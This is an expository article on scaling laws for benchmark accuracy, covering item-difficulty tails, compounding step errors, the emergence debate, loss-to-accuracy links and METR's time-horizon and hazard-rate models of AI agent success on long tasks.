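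1. The items harder than the model's ability make up a share Ke^(−λθ) of the benchmark, which equals KC^(−aλ). The model fails most of its attempts at them.
2. The model fails an item well below its ability with probability e^(−d(θ − z)), which equals e^(dz)C^(−ad). To find the total from such items, we average e^(dz) over all difficulties up to θ.
3. The density of items falls as e^(−λz), so the contribution from difficulty z varies as e^((d − λ)z).
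4. If λ is larger than d, this contribution shrinks as z increases, and the average of e^(dz) approaches a constant. The total then falls as C^(−ad), more slowly than the share of items above the model's ability.
5. If λ is smaller than d, the contribution grows with z, so most of it comes from items only slightly below the model's ability. The total then falls as C^(−aλ), like the share of items above it.

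Both cases give the same rule:

error ∝ C^(−a·min(d, λ))

If d and λ are equal, the error has an extra factor of log C. At high accuracy, a·min(d, λ) corresponds to the exponent α of the log-accuracy law.

The next table shows the error rate for a = 0.5 and d = 1. In the second column, every item has a difficulty of 0. In the other two, difficulties are exponentially distributed from 0 upward. C₀ is the compute at which ability is 0.

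| Compute | Equally hard items | Light tail, λ = 2 | Heavy tail, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 50% | 61% | 79% |
| 100 C₀ | 9.1% | 15% | 40% |
| 10⁴ C₀ | 0.99% | 1.9% | 15% |
| 10⁶ C₀ | 0.10% | 0.20% | 4.9% |
| 10⁸ C₀ | 0.010% | 0.020% | 1.6% |

With the light tail, the error is eventually twice that of the equally hard items, but both fall with an exponent of 0.5, so the mixture of difficulties changes only the prefactor A. Four times as much compute would offset the doubling. With the heavy tail, the exponent is 0.25, so a hundredfold increase in compute eventually reduces the error by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 10.

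The two benchmarks also differ in which items the model still fails. At 10⁸ C₀ in the heavy-tailed benchmark, the hardest 1% of items are still above the model's ability and account for half of its failures. In the light-tailed benchmark, almost all the failures are occasional errors on items the model usually solves. One could check this by giving a strong model a second attempt at the items it missed. It would fail about half of them again in the heavy-tailed case, but fewer than one in a thousand in the light-tailed case.

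*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) finds a similar limit for repeated attempts in a simplified model, where the exponent of pass@k grows with more training data until the tail of the difficulty distribution caps it.

If difficulties follow a bell curve, their tail is lighter than any exponential, so the final exponent is ad, though it can take a long time to appear. With standard deviation s, the error eventually becomes e^(d²s²/2) times the error on questions of average difficulty. For d = 1 and s = 0.55, the value measured for ARC-Challenge, this factor is only 1.16. With the same d and s = 3, it is 90, and the final power law appears only once ability is more than nine units above the average difficulty. Until then, the curve is shallower and gradually steepens.

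The rule also changes if items differ in discrimination. Success rates rise most slowly on the items with the lowest discrimination, so these items eventually account for most of the error. If discriminations follow a gamma distribution, which extends down to zero, the average error falls as a power of log compute, which is slower than any power of compute.

### What low accuracies require

Low accuracies provide another test. For a single logistic item, or an average over items with the same discrimination, a 1% increase in compute can raise the success rate by at most about ad per cent of its current value. Under the log-accuracy law, the corresponding increase is α × (−log Q) per cent, which gets larger as accuracy falls. The Apple fits use corrected accuracies down to about 7%, where −log Q is 2.7. For the law to hold there, ad must be at least 2.7 times α.

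The exponent at high accuracy therefore cannot be ad. If all items have the same discrimination and the log-accuracy law holds exactly from 7% to nearly 100%, its exponent must come from a heavy tail, with α = aλ. Individual items must then improve much more steeply with compute than the benchmark as a whole. HellaSwag would be a good place to test this by plotting success on each item against compute, because its items have such similar measured difficulties. If most of these curves were no steeper than the benchmark's average curve, a heavy tail could not explain HellaSwag's exponent.

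The argument is weaker if discrimination varies across items, since steep items could determine the low end of the curve and shallow ones the high end. It also assumes that the law is exact, but the published fits show only that it holds approximately.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Researchers often have only average scores for large models, without results on individual items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a similar formula for whole benchmarks:

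score = σ(s(θ − D))

Here θ is a model's overall capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and s is the slope of the benchmark's curve. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The overlap between benchmarks lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. They interpret the slope as reflecting how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks range from very easy to very hard, a model needs a large gain in capability to go from solving a few to solving most of them.

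The slope alone cannot measure the spread in difficulty, because it also depends on how gradually accuracy rises on each item. Equally hard items with a discrimination of 2 give a slope of 2. Items with sharp thresholds give exactly the same curve if their difficulties follow a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 0.91. Distinguishing these cases requires results on individual items.

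Ho and colleagues did not use training compute to estimate capability, so they could check afterwards how the two are related. Capability appeared to grow linearly with the natural log of compute. For each unit increase in that log, capability rose by 0.18 in Meta's LLaMA models, 0.20 in LLaMA 2 and 0.12 in LLaMA 3.1. Each family has only four models in the data, too few to rule out a slight curve. Pooling all the models with known compute gives a steeper slope of 0.22, but newer models tend to have better training methods as well as more compute, so the pooled slope exaggerates the effect of compute.

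They also tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. The straight line reaches a perfect score at a finite capability, while the logistic curve only approaches one, with an error that falls as a power of compute. The scores therefore provide very little evidence about the tail of the error curve, where the exponent would appear.

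Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of the authors work, now maintains an updated version of this scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings such as the amount of thinking allowed, so a higher capability can reflect more computing during the test as well as more training. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to results on individual tasks and ranked models in a similar order to the index. This suggests that averaging the items does not greatly distort the ranking, though it does not test how capability grows with compute.

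### Ability and model size

If the language models in a sample differ mainly in size, an estimated "ability" may be little more than a measure of size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes this criticism of latent factor models, which use a few hidden quantities to explain the correlations between scores. Kearns fitted such a model to results on 19 difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common, and it correlated moderately with the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² = 0.47).

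Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities" model, in which model size influences several capabilities and these determine the scores through a logistic curve. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. Kearns credits the model with removing the dominant factor, but the change to a logistic curve was probably responsible, because a version with the curve and without model size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%).

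The other comparisons are mixed. The structured model did better on criteria that penalise extra complexity, while the version without size fitted slightly better on the other measures. On tasks left out of the fit, the structured model had a mean squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

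Model size accounts for only part of the correlation between scores on different tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters. The remaining correlation could reflect better data, better training methods or further training on similar tasks.

Even so, if ability is estimated from accuracy in models that differ mainly in compute, saying that accuracy curves rise because ability rises does not add an independent cause. The assumption of a shared ability can still be tested, for example by using results on easy items to predict results on hard ones. Models also depart from a single ability scale in recognisable ways. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images.

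### Growth of ability and the spread of difficulty

The rule for the exponent assumes that ability grows linearly with log compute and that difficulty has an exponential tail. Neither assumption comes from a theory of training, and they cannot be tested separately using accuracy curves alone. For example, if ability grew as the square root of compute, the error on a single item would fall as exp(−d√C), faster than any power law. The benchmark could still follow a power law if its difficulties had a much heavier tail. If the share of items harder than z fell as 1/z, the benchmark's error would fall roughly as 1/√C.

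Results on individual items can help distinguish these cases. If ability grows linearly with log compute, items with the same discrimination need the same factor of increase in compute to go from 10% to 90% success, whether they are easy or hard. If ability grows as the square root of compute, harder items need a smaller factor than easier ones.

A measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models would be better still. *CurveShift* (2026) uses difficulty labels that people assigned before any model attempted the tasks. It points out that estimating difficulty from models' answers is circular if the estimates are then used to study how capability relates to difficulty. A statistical model that gives each AI model a single ability largely reproduced the apparent shift of recent gains towards harder tasks. This is some support for putting models on one scale, but not for any particular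 relation between that scale and compute.

The time people take to complete a task is another possible measure of difficulty. *CurveShift* cites a finding that difficulty estimated from models' answers rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. If so, an exponential tail of difficulty would correspond to a power-law tail of completion times, and one could estimate λ by timing people on the benchmark's tasks. Adding more long tasks to the benchmark could then lower the exponent even if the models stayed the same.

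## Answers that need every step right

In the simplest error-decay process, an answer takes n steps and is right only if every step is right, as when dialling a telephone number from memory. If each step fails independently with probability ε, the answer is right with probability Q = (1 − ε)^n, and −log Q is close to nε when ε is small. If ε falls with training compute C as c/C^α, then −log Q ≈ nc/C^α, which is the log-accuracy law with A = nc.

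The approximation −log Q ≈ nε is poor only for short answers at low accuracy. If five-step answers are right 7% of the time, each step fails 41% of the time, so nε is 2.1, while −log Q is 2.7. For fifty-step answers with the same accuracy, nε is 2.6, which is much closer to −log Q.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had already used an exact version of this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Their loss per token, ℓ, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The probability of a correct token is therefore exp(−ℓ), and the probability Q that all L tokens of an answer are correct is exp(−Lℓ). Since −log Q equals Lℓ, it falls as a power of model size if ℓ does. They plotted accuracy against the number of parameters instead of compute.

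The next table compares answers of 5 and 50 steps. The loss per step is 0.4 at compute C₀ and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.30.

| Compute | Loss per step | Accuracy, 5 steps | Accuracy, 50 steps | Average number of wrong steps in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 0.4 | 14% | 0.0000002% | 16.5 |
| 10 C₀ | 0.2 | 37% | 0.005% | 9.1 |
| 100 C₀ | 0.1 | 61% | 0.7% | 4.8 |
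| 1,000 C₀ | 0.05 | 78% | 8% | 2.4 |
| 10⁴ C₀ | 0.025 | 88% | 29% | 1.2 |
| 10⁵ C₀ | 0.0125 | 94% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 10⁶ C₀ | 0.00625 | 97% | 73% | 0.3 |

The long answers are almost never right at first, although the number of wrong steps roughly halves from each row to the next. On a logarithmic compute axis, the two accuracy curves have exactly the same shape, but the curve for 50 steps lies further to the right. Reaching the same accuracy with 50 steps takes about 2,100 times as much compute, because C^α has to be ten times larger to offset ten times as many steps.

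Longer answers therefore delay the rise in accuracy without making it steeper. In this example, each tenfold increase in compute replaces Q by its square root, which adds at most 25 percentage points (from 25% to 50%), whatever the answer's length. The exponent would have to be about 1.8 for a tenfold increase in compute to raise accuracy from 5% to 95%.

### Arithmetic and the dispute over emergence

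Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers grade the answers.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested models of the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to rise suddenly as model size increased. The paper then regraded the same outputs by counting how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, and this count fell smoothly with model size.

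They also generated more test questions, because a very low accuracy can look like zero on a small test. In the table above, for example, a model trained with 10 C₀ gets a fifty-step answer right about once in 22,000 attempts. With the larger tests, every model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as expected if accuracy is (1 − ε)^n. This is good evidence for compounding, but weaker evidence about how errors fall with scale, because the family had only four models and the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

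The group then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher had listed by hand were graded either by exact match with a target text or by all-or-nothing marks for multiple choice. The group also created jumps deliberately, using image classifiers that improved smoothly on single images. These classifiers seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the group counted only sets of images that the classifier got entirely right.

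Other scientists replied that the argument does not fully dispel the idea of emergence, Quanta Magazine reported. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), denies that the claimed abilities "evaporate" and calls the threshold for emergence that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used in BIG-Bench notably stringent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say only that some claimed cases are artefacts, and they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

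The disagreement is partly about which measure matters. Someone who needs a correct sum gains little from an answer with only one wrong digit, so a late rise in accuracy is real for that person even if the errors fell gradually. The log-accuracy law describes a smooth curve in any case. Explaining that curve by compounding errors requires evidence that the error per step falls as a power law. A smooth improvement across four models is too little to establish that.

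### Length and the fitted constants

If two benchmarks require the same kind of step, compounding predicts that they will share an exponent and that A will be proportional to the number of steps. Krajewski and colleagues released their fitted constants but did not compare them with answer length. Three pairs of their benchmarks cover similar subjects, which allows a rough check of the first prediction. The last two columns of the table show the ratio of −log Q on the harder benchmark of each pair to −log Q on the easier one. Compounding predicts that this ratio will stay the same as compute grows.

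| Harder and easier benchmark | Exponents | Ratio of −log Q at 10²¹ FLOPs | Ratio at 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy | 0.186, 0.184 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| LBPP, HumanEval | 0.138, 0.175 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| WebQS, TriviaQA | 0.129, 0.207 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The ARC results are consistent with Challenge questions needing 2.4 times as many steps as Easy ones, or with each step being 2.4 times as likely to fail, because the curve depends only on the product nc. A mixture of difficulties could also produce this pattern if the two benchmarks had equally heavy tails of hard questions. The other pairs don't share an exponent, although the LBPP value is uncertain because all the models scored low on it. Exponents vary widely across the twelve benchmarks, so the error per step would have to fall at quite different rates for different kinds of task.

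A better test would run the same series of models on tasks that differ only in length, such as adding 5-digit and 50-digit numbers. Research on AI agents has measured how success varies with task length, though usually for one model at a time.

The same argument gives the law with separate terms for parameters and tokens. Suppose that the loss per step is a/N^α + b/D^β, the form that Hoffmann and colleagues used for text but without its constant. Over n steps the losses add up, so

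−log Q = na/N^α + nb/D^β

This is the Apple formula with A = na and B = nb. A single process with two sources of error is enough to give the formula, without assuming that a model must pass two separate tests. The derivation also gives a stricter prediction, that a longer answer should increase both terms by the same factor.

If ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy questions differed only in length, the parameter and token terms should both be larger on ARC-Challenge by the same factor. They aren't. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 137 billion tokens, the fitted parameter term is 1.8 times as large on ARC-Challenge as on ARC-Easy, while the token term is 3.4 times as large. Either the two sets of questions differ in more than length, or the data do not separate the two terms well. In most of the training runs, parameters and tokens increased together, so raising the exponent on one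 term and lowering it on the other produces nearly the same curve.

### The irreducible part of the loss

Leaving out Hoffmann and colleagues' constant E, the irreducible loss, needs a justification. No amount of training removes this part of the loss. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) notes that researchers often attribute it to the entropy of natural text.

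If each of an answer's n steps had such a constant E, −log Q would never fall below nE, so accuracy could never exceed e^(−nE). With E = 0.01 per step, accuracy could be at most 95% for five steps and 61% for fifty.

The derivation therefore works only if the irreducible loss is zero on the tokens that decide whether the answer is right. This is plausible for many tasks. A model explaining a sum might begin with "First" or "To". Both are acceptable, but the uncertainty between them adds to the loss. The digits of the result, however, have only one correct value. Average loss on ordinary text includes both kinds of token, so it cannot be inserted directly into the formula. The formula requires the loss on the deciding tokens, which may or may not fall as a power law.

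Accuracy also depends on how the model chooses tokens. The formula exp(−ℓ) assumes that the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If it always picks the most probable token instead, it will pick the correct one whenever that token's probability is above 50%, which means a loss below log 2, or about 0.69. The model can then answer perfectly while its loss is still well above zero, so the simple link between loss and accuracy no longer holds.

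In an appendix, Krajewski and colleagues fitted −log Q = A/C^α + E, where the constant E puts a ceiling of e^(−E) on accuracy. For seven of the twelve benchmarks, the best fit had no ceiling below 100%, as the derivation requires. The fitted ceilings for the others included 90% for PIQA, 91% for HellaSwag and 95% for LAMBADA. Adding a ceiling reduced the average forecasting error on HellaSwag from 3.0 to 0.8 percentage points. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the ceilings to mislabelled or ambiguous questions. On LAMBADA, the ceiling could also be partly due to last words that can't be predicted from the passage.

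We can learn little from these fits about benchmarks on which the models are far from perfect. For Winogrande and WebQS, the group obtained ceilings of 78% and 51% but considered them unlikely to be correct. The fits for GSM8K and HumanEval showed no ceiling, but under the fitted law even the largest models solved only about 62% and 42% of the items, so a small constant would have been hard to detect.

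### Unequal steps, corrections and mixed lengths

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo state in a footnote that token errors are not independent, and in an appendix that a constant error rate per token is "empirically false". Dependence between tokens matters less than it seems, because the probability of an exact text is always the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the correct earlier tokens. So if a question has only one acceptable answer, and the model produces it in a single attempt with probability p, then −log p is exactly the sum of the losses on the answer's tokens.

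The problem is replacing that sum with n times an average loss. A model that has written "Wolfgang Amadeus" will almost certainly continue with "Mozart", so a three-word answer may contain only one uncertain step. The constant A should then grow with the number of uncertain steps, which may be much smaller than the number of tokens.

Mistakes can also cluster on certain questions. Suppose answers take ten steps and 10% of all steps are wrong. If the errors are independent, 35% of the answers are right. If the model misunderstands one question in ten and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes elsewhere, 90% are right. In the second case, −log Q would still be nearly equal to the error rate per step, so the exponent would stay the same. But longer answers would be no less accurate, so A would no longer depend on length. Measuring how A grows with length would therefore show how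 far the errors are independent.

A model that writes out its reasoning may detect and repair a wrong step. If it repairs a share r of its errors, the error rate per step becomes (1 − r)ε. Repairing 80% of them would reduce A to a fifth of its value and leave the exponent unchanged. But larger models may repair a larger share. If the unrepaired share falls as 1/C^γ, the exponent rises to α + γ. This might help to explain why GSM8K, which grades only the final answer, has the highest exponent in the Apple study, though the study did not measure corrections. A model cannot repair its errors in a test that requires an exact text, because the correction itself would make the text wrong.

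Real benchmarks also mix answers of different lengths, which changes the shape of the curve. Suppose half the questions in the earlier example need 5 steps and half need 50. The average accuracy rises from 7% at C₀ to 18%, 31%, 43%, 58%, 74% and 85%. For a single length, the exponent is 0.30 throughout. For the mixture, it is about 0.20 over the first tenfold increase in compute, drops to 0.15 in the middle of the range, and rises to 0.27 by the end. In the middle, the model already solves most of the short questions but hardly any of the long ones.

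At high accuracy the exponent returns to 0.30, and A approaches c times the average length. This fails if very long answers are too common. If the share of answers longer than n steps falls as 1/n^b, with b below 1, the average length is infinite and the final exponent is αb. The lengths then limit the exponent, just as a heavy tail of difficult questions does, until only the benchmark's longest answers remain.

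### Wrong options in multiple-choice questions

Compounding applies least well to multiple-choice benchmarks, where the model usually does not write an answer. The grader calculates the probability that the model gives to each option and marks the question correct if the right option has the highest. The right option can have a probability of one in a million and the question will still be marked correct if the other options are less likely. The exponential of minus the loss on the right option therefore has no fixed relation to accuracy.

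In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied this problem with five model families and twelve benchmarks. In their example, a model gives 40% probability to the right option out of four. The model is right if the remaining 60% is spread evenly, with 20% on each wrong option, but wrong if it all goes to one of them. The loss on the right option is the same in both cases.

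They measured how closely each question's result rose with training compute at each stage of calculating its score. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a rank correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-probability of the right option. After they divided that probability by the total for all four options, only about 40% had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

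The probability of the wrong options tended to rise with compute too, perhaps because better models learn what a plausible answer looks like. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these variations do not cancel out when averaged over questions. They suggest forecasting the probability of each option on each question separately, but leave open whether this is feasible. The Apple curves show that average accuracy can still be regular when all the models share one training method.

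The log-accuracy law's average forecasting error is about 1.5 percentage points on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and 2.6 on the other six. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the law does on multiple choice, because guessing leaves less room for scores to vary. Even so, the law does well on benchmarks where a model writes no steps whose errors could compound. Extending the derivation to these benchmarks would require treating the pieces of knowledge behind a choice as its steps, and nobody observes those directly.

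### From text loss to benchmark error

Another route to the law avoids counting steps and starts from a model's loss on ordinary text. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three sets of data. They noticed that the average error on 17 tasks fell exponentially as the loss L decreased, and described it with

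error = m − k e^(−γL)

Here m is the error of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ are fitted constants. They combined this link with the usual law for loss, L = E + λ/C^η, where λ and η are constants for models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Substituting the second formula into the first gives

Q = (1 − m) + k e^(−γE) exp(−γλ/C^η)

The first term, 1 − m, is the accuracy of a model that only guesses. If unlimited training would remove every error, k e^(−γE) must equal m. Correcting Q for guessing then leaves exp(−γλ/C^η), which is the log-accuracy law with A = γλ and α = η, where γ takes the place of the number of steps.

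The objection about irreducible loss doesn't apply to this route, because E only changes a constant in front of the exponential, and it doesn't matter whether the loss on any particular token falls to zero. But the exponential link is itself a pattern fitted to data. Compounding could explain it if the loss on the deciding tokens fell in proportion to the reducible part of the text loss, but checking this would again require direct measurement.

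Gadre and colleagues applied this method to six small models and predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, with a twentieth of the compute needed to train it. They chose tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance by ten points or more, which excluded abilities that appear only at larger scale. Errors on individual tasks were harder to predict.

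A single exponential link to average text loss cannot explain why exponents differ between benchmarks. A model has only one loss on a given body of text, so such a link would give every benchmark the same exponent, η. The Apple exponents for ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, LAMBADA and HumanEval are similar, and close to the exponent in the Microsoft law for validation loss, but those for HellaSwag and GSM8K are much higher. Loss on text closer to each task might account for these differences.

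Later work has tested this route only indirectly. Krajewski and colleagues compared their direct law with two-stage forecasts, but those forecasts did not use an exponential link. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe an S-shaped link as the typical choice and the exponential as an alternative. The Apple group came closer to a test when it successfully forecast the average score on ten benchmarks directly, using the formula that the exponential link implies, with a ceiling of 100%.

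Loss can also predict accuracy poorly on narrower sets of questions. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a separate logistic curve to each MMLU subject. The curves matched accuracy closely for most subjects, with an R² above 0.9, but R² was only 0.40 for college chemistry, 0.24 for global facts, and zero for professional law.

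## AI agents on longer tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing any errors. If mistakes accumulate, agents should succeed less often on longer tasks, and the shape of the decline should show how the mistakes combine. The curves in this section plot a single trained agent's success rate against task length.

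If each step of a task has the same independent chance of failure, as in the compounding argument for training compute, doubling the task's length squares the success rate.

### METR's time horizon

Most of the data come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested agents on software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and reasoning tasks that a program could score. It defined a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and for each agent it fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of length. The length at which this curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so the time horizon is not the time an agent spends working.

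The horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) then expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the new suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because so few of the tasks were still hard for the model.

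METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. Errors in such times affect the horizons more than how fast they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of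 2.3.

### A constant hazard rate

An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

Q = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. A long chain of equally risky subtasks, all of which must succeed, would produce this formula. It gives the same result whether we treat an hour's work as sixty one-minute subtasks or six ten-minute ones.

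Ord drew exponential curves over the success rates of six agents. They fitted about as well overall as the logistic curves and used one constant per agent instead of two, but Ord did not formally compare the fits with a statistical test. If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original study, Kwa and colleagues reported horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

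Both horizons in the ratio of 0.25, though, come from the fitted logistic curve, so the ratio is not an independent measurement. A logistic curve with slope β always gives a ratio of (1/4)^(1/β). The fitted slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.01, which gives 0.25 whatever the model's actual success rate on 15-minute tasks. The comparison is therefore between two formulas and involves the data only indirectly.

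People departed more clearly from the constant-hazard curve. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard they would succeed on about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks. In the graph that Ord used, they succeeded on more than 20%. People may correct their mistakes better than agents do, or the difference may come from averaging people of different ability, as with the practice curves.

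### Falling hazard rates

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies when things fail. It allows the hazard rate to change:

Q = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1), where k is the shape parameter, so it is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The negative logarithm of Q is (t/h)^k log 2, which is a power law in task length with exponent k. Fitting k therefore measures how fast −log Q grows with task length. A simple chain of independent errors would give k = 1.

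With k = 0.7 and a horizon of one hour, an agent succeeds on a four-hour task 16% of the time, because 4^0.7 is 2.64 and 2^(−2.64) is 0.16. Under a constant hazard, it would succeed 6% of the time. For a 15-minute task, 0.25^0.7 is 0.38 and the success rate is 77%, compared with 84% under a constant hazard. An agent with a falling hazard rate therefore does better on long tasks than its half-life suggests, but worse on short ones. Setting k to 0.7 also makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon, the typical ratio that Kwa and colleagues reported.

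Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every agent. For the best agents they were between 0.6 and 0.9, so doubling the length of a task multiplied −log Q by between 1.5 and 1.9 instead of 2. For people the estimate was 0.37. With a horizon of an hour and a half, that gives a success rate of 22% on twelve-hour tasks, in line with the graph.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a correction from February 2026, Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every agent. The better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a curve with an extra constant always fits at least as well. It remained puzzling that Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but a mediocre 80% horizon. A lower k would explain this, but its estimated k was similar to that of other agents. Ord suggested that the data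 for any single agent may be too noisy.

The Weibull curve does not fit better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton found the Weibull preferable for seven language models and the logistic for seven others. In a larger comparison, METR (2026) fitted several kinds of curve, leaving out one family of related tasks at a time, and then predicted the results on the omitted family. A logistic curve with the same slope for all agents predicted best, while the Weibull and most other logistic versions did about equally well. The choice of curve changed the estimated 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two.

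The curves are sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The failures had made the logistic curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic, and we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

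### Safer attempts or a mixture of tasks

A hazard rate can fall because each attempt becomes less likely to fail as it proceeds. An agent repairing an unfamiliar program may misunderstand it at the start, but its risk of failure may drop once it has found the right files and a way to test them. Hamilton suggests that people, similarly, seldom fail later if they understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes.

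The average hazard rate can also fall without any attempt becoming safer, because attempts at harder tasks tend to fail earlier. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have a half-life of four hours. The average hazard rate starts at 1.47 per hour. After an hour, 93% of the attempts that haven't failed are at tasks with the four-hour half-life, and the average has dropped to 0.35 per hour. Ord warned in a footnote to the original essay that mixing easier and harder tasks could produce this effect, even if each task had a constant hazard rate.

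As with the exponential learners, if hazard rates across tasks follow a gamma distribution with shape a and scale s, the average success rate at task length t is (1 + st)^(−a), which is a power law for long tasks. So the chance of success can decay exponentially within each task while the average across the benchmark falls as a power of task length. In this case, the explanation combines a mixture of difficulties with an error-decay process.

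The two possibilities can't be distinguished from the fitted Weibull curves either, because any Weibull curve with k below 1 is exactly an average of curves with constant hazards. METR's analysis also uses only whether an attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. The curve at four hours is based on four-hour tasks, not on following agents hour by hour through the same task. The falling hazard rate is therefore inferred from different tasks, and long tasks may differ from short ones in ways other than length.

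Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks lasting between 1.5 and 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2.25 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task of this length, all six attempts would have the same result on only 3% of tasks.

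Even a broad gamma mixture does not spread the tasks widely enough to match GPT-5's results. With a = 1, success rates on tasks at the horizon are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and six attempts would all have the same outcome on 29% of those tasks. GPT-5's attempts had the same outcome on about two thirds. This fits sharp difficulty thresholds better than a steady risk of failure per minute.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If success depended only on the system and the length of the task, a system's attempts at a task should have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of system-task pairs, including many where the task was far too easy or too hard for the system. The actual figure was 83%. Differences between tasks of the same length must therefore account for a good part of the results. This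 favours a mixture of task difficulties, but it does not show that the hazard rate within each attempt is constant.

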